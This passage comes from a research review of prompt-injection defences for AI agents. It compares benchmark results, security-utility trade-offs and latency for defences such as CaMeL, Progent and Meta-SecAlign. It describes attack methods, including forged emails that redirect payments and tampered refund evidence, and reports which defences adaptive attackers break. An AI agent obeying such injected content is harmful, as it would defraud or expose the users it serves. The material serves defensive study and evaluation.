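The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty, and repeating an attack doesn't help where it can't work. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the others. The formula then applies only to the 63%, and the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. But the chance in the other 37% could be very small instead of zero, or the attempts could be so alike that they tend to fail together, so this doesn't prove that those scenarios are safe. An attacker who learned from each failure would push the rates up, but evidently not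 by enough to close the gap.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap when it worked as an agent operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the setting and the number of attempts.

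Newer models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July for a benchmark of indirect injections:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

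With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent. If these were independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The improvement over Opus 4.8 looks real, since Anthropic measured both models on the same benchmark. The Opus 4.5 figures may come from a different benchmark, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% probably overstates the progress.

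The GPT figures show the risk of measuring progress on a single test. Yin and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and that OpenAI announced several times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injection. But GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than its predecessor on the indirect injections in the table.

Even a 0.2% success rate can be too high if the attacker has many targets. Someone who sends the same injection to 10,000 users of an email assistant would succeed against about 20 of them on average. Uneven difficulty holds down the success rate of repeated attempts, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of victims, which depends only on the average chance per user.

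### Which defences have faced equal attacks

AutoDojo comes closest to testing defences equally, because Ma and colleagues gave all ten the same six rounds of search. The ten include filters, prompt changes and systems that restrict tool calls, but no model trained to resist injections. Doubling the rounds raised AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Ma and colleagues did not repeat this check on Progent or CaMeL, where a longer search might matter more.

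Tests with larger budgets have mostly targeted text-level defences and older trained models. For each kind of defence, the table lists a demanding test by people who did not develop the defence.

| Defence | Tested by | Attacker's budget | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching, spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues | No fixed limit | Above 95% |
| PIGuard | Yin and colleagues | 15,000 practice queries, then 10 attempts per case | 92% |
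| Meta-SecAlign | Yin and colleagues | 15,000 practice queries, then 10 attempts per case | 100% |
| SecPO, PIPETTE | No outside test | – | – |
| MELON | He, Zhu and colleagues | Up to 200 attempts per case | 82% |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues | Six rounds, with a substitute policy writer | 0.5% to 7.7% |
| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues | Six rounds | 0.0% to 1.8% |

SecPO and PIPETTE have withstood hundreds of attack attempts per case, more than Progent or CaMeL have, but only in their developers' own tests. Attention Tracker, a detector that reads a model's internal signals, missed 69% of ordinary injections and every adaptive one on a benchmark that Narisetty and colleagues cite. They also list FIDES and RTBAS among the systems tested only with static attacks.

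More attempts shouldn't help an attacker against a fixed rule, but they could help where a model writes the policy or fills in the details of a permitted call. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing attacks that use only the actions a policy already allows, as the false-account attack does.

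## Whether security must cost utility when tasks depend on outside content

The false-account attack works because the user has told the agent to take an account number from an email. Some researchers conclude from such cases that a defence that weakens the influence of a stranger's text will also spoil legitimate tasks, because a useful agent must sometimes let such text determine what it does. The AutoDojo results fit this view, since filters protected agents least when the user's request left the most unspecified.

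Other researchers attribute the loss of utility to crude defences. An agent may need an account number from an email, but it doesn't need to obey an instruction in that email to forward private mail, and a good defence would let it use the number and stop it from forwarding the mail. These researchers point to filters that react to suspicious words, training examples that are too uniform and models that write bad policies, all of which developers can improve.

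Both sides can accept Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's point that no agent can tell a genuine email from a fake one if everything it can check about them is the same. They disagree about how much of the measured loss in utility comes from such cases.

### Obeying, processing or dropping the text

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a model handled suspicious text properly or discarded it. The difference matters in translation, where a model should neither obey an instruction in a product review nor omit it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SecFid benchmark to measure this difference.

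Each of SecFid's 1,168 instances has a question planted in a document. In one, the model has to list the universities in a text that mentions two, and the planted question asks which state Stanford University is in. If the model obeys the question, its output contains "California". If it processes the question as part of the document, it adds Stanford to the list, and if it drops the question, it lists only the other two. The remaining tasks involve counting, translation and editing. The two main scores are

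- Security = 1 − share of outputs that obey the planted text
- Fidelity = 1 − share of outputs that drop it

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations, covering 15 models, eight defended versions and various reasoning settings. None scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. Meta-SecAlign raised the model's security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

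These figures exaggerate how much utility the defence loses, because the fidelity score also credits outputs that didn't keep the text. A model that answers only "California" has failed to list any universities, but SecFid doesn't count the question as dropped, so the output raises the score. Refusals raise it too. The share of outputs that processed the text is a better measure.

| Model and defence | Obeyed | Dropped | Processed |
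|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

ISE and ASIDE change the model's architecture so that it handles instructions and data differently. The rows don't add up to 100% because some outputs both obey the text and process it, and others do neither.

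With Meta-SecAlign, both Llama models processed the planted text more often than before. For the larger one, the share of outputs that processed the text without obeying it must have risen from at most 48% to at least 69%. DefensiveTokens did considerable damage by often making the 8B model drop the text. Of the planted questions that the undefended 8B model had obeyed, the model dropped 60% and processed 27% with DefensiveTokens, compared with 37% and 54% with Meta-SecAlign.

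### Whether the loss is inevitable

An earlier abstract of *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, which the conference's website lists with a different subtitle, claimed that defences "inevitably impair" a model's ability to process harmless text that resembles instructions. The final abstract doesn't use the word "inevitably", and the paper concludes that the trade-off is not fixed.

Hermon and colleagues' own training experiment is good evidence that security need not cost utility. They fine-tuned the smaller Meta-SecAlign model to prefer processing the planted text to dropping it, and dropping it to obeying it. They trained it on counting, extraction and translation, then tested it on editing. The share of outputs that dropped the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share that processed it rose from 43.2% to 80.6%. The model still obeyed the text less than 1% of the time. However, the experiment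 tested only one small model, on fixed questions much like those in its training. A model trained to process suspicious text might be easier for an adaptive attacker to hijack.

More reasoning also improved security with little loss of fidelity. On the *SecFid* benchmark's web page, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare seven hosted models at minimal and high reasoning effort. Average security rose from 70.5% to 83.1%, while fidelity fell by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.4 improved on both, from 74.0% to 91.4% in security and from 83.2% to 83.8% in fidelity.

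In a further test with 252 tool-use scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, had higher security than an undefended Llama 3.3 70B (100% vs. 72.2%) and higher fidelity (72.6% vs. 44.0%). Meta-SecAlign did lower the Llama model's fidelity in this test, to 31.7%.

The earlier abstract also announced a proof that no universal defence exists. The argument in the final paper concerns a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or delete it. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, C₁ the cost of a hijack and C₂ the cost of losing a harmless passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC₁, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C₂, so the system should delete it when

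α > C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a hijack would cost a payment agent €1,000 and mistakenly deleting a legitimate sentence would cost €10, the agent should delete any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service where those costs are €1 and €10, the threshold is 91%.

No single threshold suits both, so an operator has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. This doesn't prove that every defence must damage harmless text, because a system can also keep the passage but prevent it from directing the system's actions, as FIDES does when it stores an email in a variable. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such options.

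### What trained defences react to

Defences may drop harmless text because of how developers train them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that attacks in training data tend to come late in the input, repeat the same words and cover few topics, so a model can learn to reject these features without learning to recognise an attack. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign, and five filters, on harmless inputs only.

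Researchers tested the effect of position by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the questions placed first and 89.6% of those placed second. Its accuracy on the questions placed second was 3.8%, compared with 48.6% for the undefended model. Mistral with StruQ failed to answer 62.2% of the questions placed second.

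Llama with StruQ left 90.0% unanswered, but this is weaker evidence of a fault. Llama's prompt put the second question in the section for outside data. StruQ trains the model not to follow instructions there, so ignoring the question was arguably correct. Mistral's prompt put both questions in the user's message.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of particular words with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. The ProtectAI filter flagged 53.9% of these prompts and 13.8% of ordinary harmless ones, while Lakera's filter flagged 58.5% and 9.1%. Removing the words reduced ProtectAI's rate to 23.8% but Lakera's only to 47.7%, so something else must have caused most of Lakera's false alarms. The trained models wrongly flagged at most 16% of the same prompts when asked to classify them.

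Li and colleagues also report that average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. They attribute this to unfamiliar topics. However, five of the six averages in this comparison are identical to those from the two-question test, so position alone may explain this decline too.

Accuracy on the questions placed first gives a better idea of the general loss. On MMLU, Llama's fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 46% to about 30% with either defence. Even these figures are uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended models received one question at a time or two.

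Ignoring a user's second question doesn't improve security, so this part of the loss of utility comes from crude training. StruQ and SecAlign are also older than SecPO and PIPETTE, which were designed to preserve utility and largely did so in their developers' tests.

### Tasks that change along the way

Models in the SecFid core test and the exam tests only had to write answers. *AgentDyn* examines agents that need outside instructions to act. It has 560 attack cases and 60 user tasks, which cover shopping, software development and daily life and take 7.1 steps on average. In every task the agent must revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from someone other than the user. For example, a bank may respond to a large transfer by asking for a one-time code that it has just emailed. The agent must then look for the code in the inbox, although the user never mentioned a code.

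By this standard, paying a bill stored in a file is an easy task, because the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it reads anything. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to the paper.

| Defence (GPT-4o) | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
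| Sandwiching | 31.2% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 27.6% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped nearly all attacks, but they also blocked the helpful instructions. PromptGuard 2 let the helpful instructions through. However, it discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection, so the agent lost information it needed whenever there was an attack.

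CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, because it finishes its program before the first tool call and every task requires an action that nobody could have planned. This result identifies a kind of task that CaMeL excludes but doesn't measure how often users ask for such tasks. The agents also had instructions not to ask the user for confirmation, even though asking would have been the simplest way to get an unexpected step approved.

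Progent failed for a different reason. With so many tools, the model that writes its policy often assigned the wrong permissions, and these errors accumulated until the agent could hardly use any tool. Progent completed 25.0% of clean tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7% with GPT-4o, although the two models performed about equally well without Progent. A model that writes better policies can therefore recover some of the lost utility.

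Meta-SecAlign's 70B model appears to offer the best compromise, with 55.0% benign utility and a 9.0% attack success rate. The Llama model it is based on completed only 10.0% of the tasks. Comparing the two is a poor way to measure how much utility the defence sacrifices, because training a model to resist injections is unlikely to make it five times as capable. The two agents may have differed in some other way, such as how they formatted tool calls.

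Newer models did well without any added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of tasks under the standard attack, which succeeded 0.9% of the time. Under attacks tailored to each scenario, it completed 68.2% of tasks, and 3.0% of the attacks succeeded. Together with SecPO's results on the same benchmark, this shows that a model can follow helpful instructions and still resist injections. However, *AgentDyn* concedes that its attacks are weak against recent models. The injected instructions are unrelated to the user's task, which makes them easier to recognise.

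### Attacks that alter the user's task

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a benchmark of 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the user's own task. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user says the platform's order record determines the refund, which is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains false grounds for paying $1,074.99. The agent issues a refund either way, and the attack changes only the amount.

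Zhang and colleagues call this an injection because the buyer is trying to settle something they have no authority to decide. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would count as misinformation. MetaPI makes a similar distinction.

Each case has up to six types of attack, all with the same harmful goal. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five models, with utility in the last two rows. The third column is for the part of DRIFT that removes suspicious passages from tool results.

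| Attack, with the refund as an example | None | Sandwiching | DRIFT's filter | Progent | ARGUS | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to pay more | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| A false refund policy | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| A false warning about paying less | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| A false limit on what the agent can do | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
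| A false explanation of the recorded sum | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| A false claim about what was authorised | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 12.3% | 1.3% |
| All attacks, including combined ones | 17.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign utility | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 13.3% |
| Utility under attack | 83.7% | 89.4% | 93.3% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 13.9% |

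Without a defence, false policies were more effective than orders by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). False limits and false claims about authorisation also had an advantage over orders, but it could be due to chance. DRIFT's filter changed the ranking. In runs with two of the models, it completely removed about 80% of the orders but only about 30% of the false explanations and factual claims, which look like ordinary evidence.

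Progent reduced benign utility by 20 points, with no statistically clear reduction in attack success. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, Progent blocked eight of the 116 tampered calls that agents proposed. A tampered refund uses the same tool as a correct one, and the policy usually had no independent way to check the amount.

CaMeL was secure but blocked most tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Different policies might have allowed more tasks.

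DRIFT's filter did best overall. It cut attack success by more than half, and agents under attack completed more tasks with the filter than without it. Attack success also fell, from 17.0% to 8.9%, when the system prompt named the authoritative sources in each environment, for example by putting platform policy above either party's claims. Benign utility with this prompt was 99.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the prompt reveals the principle behind their test cases, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, telling an agent who has authority over which decisions seems to improve security without harming utility.

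This is often harder in practice than in the benchmark, where every request identifies a source that can settle the disputed point. Outside the benchmark, a user might write "pay the bill in the latest email", which identifies no source other than the email.

### Three roles for the email

What a defence can safely allow depends on the role the user gives the email. Three versions of the bill errand are enough to show this, though AgentPI has similar task types.

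| Role of the email | Example of a request | What a false email could change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a value | Pay the bill in the latest email | The account or the amount |
| Selects a branch | Pay the electricity bill now if the email says it is due this week, and otherwise remind me on Friday | Whether the agent pays now |
| Has authority from the user | Do what the electricity company asks in its latest email | Which actions the agent takes |

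**Supplying a value.** Rules outside the model can safely let outside content supply a value if they can check it against something, such as the user's list of saved payees. Rules can use the list to check the account but not the amount, so the amount needs its own limit. If past electricity bills never exceeded €150, a limit of €200 would let a normal bill through and cap the loss from a false one.

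Knowing where a value came from isn't enough to trust it, even if the user approved the source. AuthGraph, a defence described by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether each parameter comes from a source the request authorises. In this errand the user has authorised the email, so AuthGraph would probably accept the attacker's number. For a company that isn't on the list, the agent needs a verified signature or the user's confirmation.

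When an email only determines which of two outcomes the agent carries out, and the user has already named both, the developer can fix them before the agent reads the email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a CaMeL-style program can contain both branches. If the payee and the payment limit are also fixed, an attacker can make the agent pay too early or too late but can't redirect the money.

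This is safe as long as the user can tolerate either outcome. If a late payment would cut off the electricity, the agent needs the due date from a source the attacker can't change, such as the customer's account with the company. Software should read the date directly from that record. A model that sees both dates might still rely on the one in the email, as agents did with the false bank balance in AgentPI.

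Some tasks require giving outside content the authority to instruct the agent. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the company's email might ask for a meter reading before payment, which the user never mentioned. A filter that removes instructions would delete that request, and CaMeL's program would have no step for the reading. SecPO's developers regard following only the appropriate outside instructions as an open problem.

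The most promising option is a set of permissions like Progent's, written in advance for this sender. A verified email from the company could let the agent submit a meter reading and pay up to a set limit into the company's saved account. Any other action would require the user's approval. This defence needs proof of who sent the email and a list of what that sender may decide. Similarly, a bank may decide how customers confirm a transfer but not who receives it.

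Even with this information, some trade-off between security and utility remains. If an attacker takes over the company's email system, the attacker's requests will have valid signatures, and the agent will carry out any that the permissions allow. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but they would also block more of the company's genuine requests or make them wait for the user.

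## How much delay a defence must add

Researchers have measured latency less carefully than security or utility. Narisetty and colleagues tabulated the reported overheads of seven systems that enforce security outside the model. Their table includes completion rates, token counts and losses of utility, but no running times. Delay also depends on choices that have little to do with a defence's design, such as which model does the checking and whether the agent has to wait for the check to finish.

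### Where the time goes

At step i of a run, let mᵢ be the time the model takes to choose an action, cᵢ the time a check takes, aᵢ the time the tool takes and hᵢ the time the agent waits for a person. If the check has to finish before the model starts, the whole run takes

T = Σ (mᵢ + cᵢ + aᵢ + hᵢ)

Some checks can run while the model is working. A classifier that looks for injections in the latest email can start at the same moment as the agent's model. The software then holds the model's tool call until the classifier has finished, so the agent waits only for the slower of the two:

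T = Σ (max(mᵢ, cᵢ) + aᵢ + hᵢ)

The table applies both formulas to a five-step version of the bill errand. The times are invented and are given in seconds. No step needs a person's approval, and the table leaves out the agent's final reply.

| Step | Model | Tool | Check | Check first | Check alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Look up the company in the saved payees | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
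| Check the account balance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pay the bill | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| File the email | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 | 19 |

Without any check, the errand takes 18 seconds. Checking first adds nine seconds. Checking alongside the model adds only one second, which comes from the second step, where the check processes a long email and takes longer than the model. Both versions do the same work and use the same number of tokens.

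### Tokens and seconds

A model can read many input tokens at once, but it writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Roughly,

time for a model call = input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed

Suppose a model reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 50. A checker that reads 5,000 tokens and answers "yes" takes about one second. A checker that reads 500 tokens and writes a 250-token explanation takes about five seconds, although it uses less than a sixth as many tokens.

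In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Tool-Guard, their defence against attackers who tamper with the descriptions of an agent's tools. At each step, Tool-Guard asks the model for the next action twice, showing it a different group of tools each time, and then makes two LLM-based checks on the action it selects. The researchers measured tokens and time on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, in runs without an attack, and averaged the times over the benchmark's four worlds.

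| Defence | Tokens, relative to no defence | Time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | 1.5× | 3.7× |
| Progent | 3.7× | 1.1× |
| DRIFT | 4.1× | 7.6× |

Progent used far more tokens than Tool-Guard but added much less delay, probably because many of its extra model calls have long inputs and short outputs. For example, the call that checks whether the policy might need revising takes the whole list of tools as input but outputs only yes or no.

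The number of model calls a defence makes is a poor guide to delay. In tests reported in *AgentSentry* (2026), the defences ProvSEEK and AttriGuard made 16.6 and 7.9 model calls per attacked run, but the runs took almost the same time, 54 and 53 seconds.

Training a defence into the model takes time before the run, when no user is waiting. SecPO's larger model took seven hours to train. If the check in the bill errand runs first and adds nine seconds each time, users will have waited seven hours in total after 2,800 errands. Some trained models still do extra work during the run. RETA, for example, has the model reason after every tool result.

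### The refusal effect

A defence that ends a run early saves time, and an average over all runs makes it look fast even if it left the user's task undone. Wang and colleagues noticed this with Progent, which took 79% of the undefended agent's time on AgentPI but completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. A fairer measure is

time per completed task = total time of all runs ÷ number of tasks completed

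It can reverse a ranking, as in this invented comparison of three agents that each attempt 100 tasks:

| Agent | Average time per run | Tasks completed | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 s | 80 | 12.5 s |
| Stops early | 8 s | 30 | 26.7 s |
| Checks every tool call | 15 s | 75 | 20.0 s |

The agent that stops early has the shortest runs but takes the longest per completed task.

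On AgentPI, Progent could have matched the undefended agent's time per completed task only if the undefended agent had completed no more than about 38% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues call Progent's loss of utility catastrophic, so the undefended agent probably completed many more than that, and Progent probably took longer per completed task.

Time per completed task doesn't count the time a user spends finishing tasks the agent abandons, such as paying a bill by hand. It is also undefined when an agent completes no tasks, as with CaMeL on AgentDyn.

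Attacks can distort timings too, because a hijacked agent spends time on the attacker's task as well as the user's. He, Zhu and colleagues found that an undefended Gemini agent used extra tokens to carry out injected tasks, which made AttriGuard's token use look modest by comparison. In the travel tests by Shi, Wang and colleagues, agents with Progent were faster than undefended agents under attack (12.6 seconds against 15.7) but slightly slower when there was no attack (11.9 against 11.7).

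A defence that fails can also be slow. *MINE* (2026) reports that sandwiching made a model two to three times slower under one attack, because the model followed the injection and wrote long answers. Most real runs contain no attack, so clean runs give a better idea of the delay users will notice. *AgentSentry*'s headline figure, an increase from 26 to 50 seconds, is for attacked runs. In clean runs its agent still has to diagnose what it reads, but *AgentSentry* notes that the agent can't save time by cutting short an attacker's task.

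### The conflicting figures for Progent

Narisetty and colleagues found that agents with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as undefended agents. This doesn't strictly contradict the 79% that Wang and colleagues measured, because their figure is for time rather than calls. But an agent could hardly make 15 times as many calls and still finish sooner, so the two groups must have run Progent in very different ways.

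| | Wang and colleagues | Narisetty and colleagues | Shi, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Tasks | AgentPI | 24 AgentDojo tasks | All 97 AgentDojo tasks |
| Policy writer | Probably a person, in advance | Qwen2.5-7B, with revisions | A model |
| Cost relative to no defence | 79% of the time, 104% of the input tokens | About 15× the model calls | 1.1× the time, 3.7× the tokens |

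Progent's design gives an upper limit on the number of extra calls. Suppose a task needs n tool calls, made one at a time. An undefended agent makes n + 1 model calls, including one for the final reply. Progent adds one call for the first policy and at most two after each tool call, or 2n + 1 in all, so

total model calls = (n + 1) + (2n + 1) = 3n + 2

With five tool calls, the total rises from 6 to 17. The ratio is always below three, however long the task.

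Narisetty and colleagues attribute their 15-fold increase to writing and updating policies, but the calls needed for that can't explain it alone. The agents must also have taken many more steps or repeated failed calls, which would not be surprising with a small model writing the policies. When a bad policy blocks a legitimate tool call, the agent gets an error message and tries something else, and each new attempt can lead to another policy revision.

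The AgentPI result has the opposite problem, because Progent used only 4% more input tokens than an undefended agent. Having a model write and revise policies for dozens of tools would normally take far more, unless early refusals saved about as many tokens as the policy work used. Wang and colleagues describe Progent as requiring users to specify policies before the run, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also treats hand-written policies as the normal case and model-written ones as optional. The AgentPI runs therefore most likely used fixed policies, which would also help to explain the low utility, since a fixed policy can't adapt to what the agent reads.

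Shi, Wang and colleagues report the result closest to what we would expect from the design. A model wrote the policies, token use rose 3.7-fold, and the delay was small.

Checking a tool call against a finished policy should take almost no time. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark*, which times the company's own software for controlling agents, the slowest step for each action was adding an entry to a tamper-evident log, which took a median of 0.047 milliseconds. Nearly all of Progent's delay must therefore come from the model that writes the policies. An operator can limit this delay by switching off policy revisions, which would cut the five-call task from 17 model calls to 7. Most of the protection would remain, because in the developers' tests it came from the first policy.

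### Measured delays

Other measurements suggest that the choice between a small classifier and an LLM matters more than where the defence intervenes. They come from varied settings:

- *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) times AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.
- *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes six agents that exchange 15 messages. Software signs each message cryptographically and screens it for injections.
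- *ExpGuard* (2026) is about agents that learn from records of earlier tasks, which an attacker may have corrupted.
- *AgentBouncer* (2026) protects coding agents by checking the requests their programs make to the operating system. An LLM judges the critical requests that preset rules don't settle.

| Defence | What does the checking | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | Detector that tracks the conversation | 0.03 s per query |
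| Signed and screened messages | Software and a classifier | 0.23 s per workflow (5%) |
| PIGuard, in the *ExpGuard* tests | Small classifier | 0.7 s per task |
| ExpGuard | LLM that repairs selected records | 9.7 s per task |
| Auditor, in the *ExpGuard* tests | LLM that audits and rewrites | 24.3 s per task |
| AgentBouncer | Preset rules and an LLM | 48 s per task (79%) |

The tasks and hardware differ too much for a close comparison, but LLMs add much more delay than classifiers. Few users would notice a classifier's delay, whereas an LLM can add many seconds.

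AgentBouncer's LLM makes an average of 7.8 decisions per task, with about six seconds of added delay per decision. AgentSentinel, a similar defence, makes 63.7 LLM calls per task and more than quadruples the running time. AgentSpec, which relies only on rules, adds very little delay. To reduce the delay further, *AgentBouncer* suggests adding more resources to the preset allow and block lists, or using a faster model for the remaining decisions.

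In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, permissions that the developer sets in advance add nothing to the running time. Software can work in much the same way by storing a policy and reusing it for similar requests. An assistant that pays the same electricity company every month could reuse last month's policy without calling a model. But the software has to recognise when a request is different enough to need a new policy, and a mistake could let an attack through or block a legitimate payment.

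There is less evidence on checks that run in parallel. *AegisAgent* (2025) reports a delay of 79 milliseconds per query for a defence that runs alongside a model for recognising human activities, a much narrower job than an agent's. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* runs a detector for unusual behaviour in the background and counts no delay for it. But unless the software holds each action until such a detector has finished, the detector may report a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone, so some of the speed would come at the expense of security.

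### Which delays the method requires

A defence must add delay if the agent can't safely continue without the result of its check. DataFilter, for example, has to finish before the model starts, because the model reads the filtered email. A smaller or faster filter would shorten the wait, but it couldn't run in parallel with the model.

Task Shield judges the tool call that the model proposes, so the check can't start until the model has finished. The check could run while the tool is working, but only if the tool has no lasting effect, because software can discard the result of a balance query but can't take back a payment.

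MELON's delay looks more avoidable. Its masked run needs only the earlier tool results, so it could start at the same time as the agent's own model call, leaving only a quick comparison of the two sets of tool calls afterwards. MELON took 192% of the undefended agent's time on AgentPI, and much of that increase may come from running the two calls one after the other. However, running them together would still use as many tokens, and a service with limited computing capacity might slow down anyway.

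Tool-Guard could also add less delay. Its two requests for a next action don't depend on each other, and neither do its two checks, but the published algorithm makes the two requests one after the other. If each pair ran in parallel, the agent would wait for two rounds of model calls per step instead of four.

CaMeL is the most extreme case. He, Zhu and colleagues found that it took 10 to 100 times as long as no defence, although it had used less than three times as many tokens in an earlier test. Its design makes the agent wait for a program to be written at the start and for the quarantined model's answers along the way. Neither wait seems long enough to explain the delay, so most of it probably comes from the implementation or from programs that failed and had to be rewritten.

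### Waiting for a person

Better engineering can make requests for approval rarer, but it can't make the user answer sooner. In the Progent tests, only 6% of policy revisions needed approval. If an errand involves five revisions and each has an independent 6% chance of needing approval, then

chance of at least one request = 1 − 0.94⁵ = 27%

The expected number of requests per errand is 0.3. If the user takes a minute to answer each one, the average delay is 18 seconds, which would double the length of the bill errand. But few errands are delayed by close to 18 seconds. Nearly three quarters have no wait, most of the others take a minute longer, and one that starts while the user is asleep may take all night. A developer should therefore report how often the agent waits and how long each wait lasts, not just the average.

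Researchers who propose human approval have mostly simulated it. Shi and colleagues, for example, simulate a careless user and a perfect reviewer. Wang and colleagues list users' willingness and ability to intervene as an open problem. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they receive too many requests, and propose counting the requests in any evaluation. None of these papers measures how long people take to answer or how often they approve without reading.

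That last figure matters for security as well as speed. If a user reads only half of the requests and approves the rest automatically, the approval step can stop at most half of the fraudulent payments that reach it. The automatic approvals would also shorten the average response time, making the defence look efficient. To tell quick decisions from careless ones, researchers could plant fraudulent requests among the real ones and count how many the users approve.

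## Whether combining defences avoids the trade-off

An operator can combine defences. An agent can run on a model trained to resist injections, which adds little delay, and the software can run its slow checks only before the few actions that could do serious harm. In the invented timings for the bill errand, checking before every step added nine seconds, but checking only the payment would add two.

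Each layer can also stop attacks that another misses. A trained model may ignore an instruction to forward private mail but still pay a fraudulent account. A rule that allows payments only to saved payees would stop that payment, but not the forwarding. Christodorescu and colleagues argue for layers by analogy with computer security, where hardening one component is rarely enough and engineers place fixed checks at several levels, from the hardware up to the application.

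Two layers of defence may miss the same attacks while their false alarms and delays add up. How serious this is depends on how often the layers make the same mistakes.

### Two layers in numbers

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks and block 5% of harmless tasks, and either can block on its own. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks (10% × 10%) and 90.25% of harmless tasks (95% × 95%) get past both. If the layers always err on the same cases, adding the second doesn't change either rate.

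Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between:

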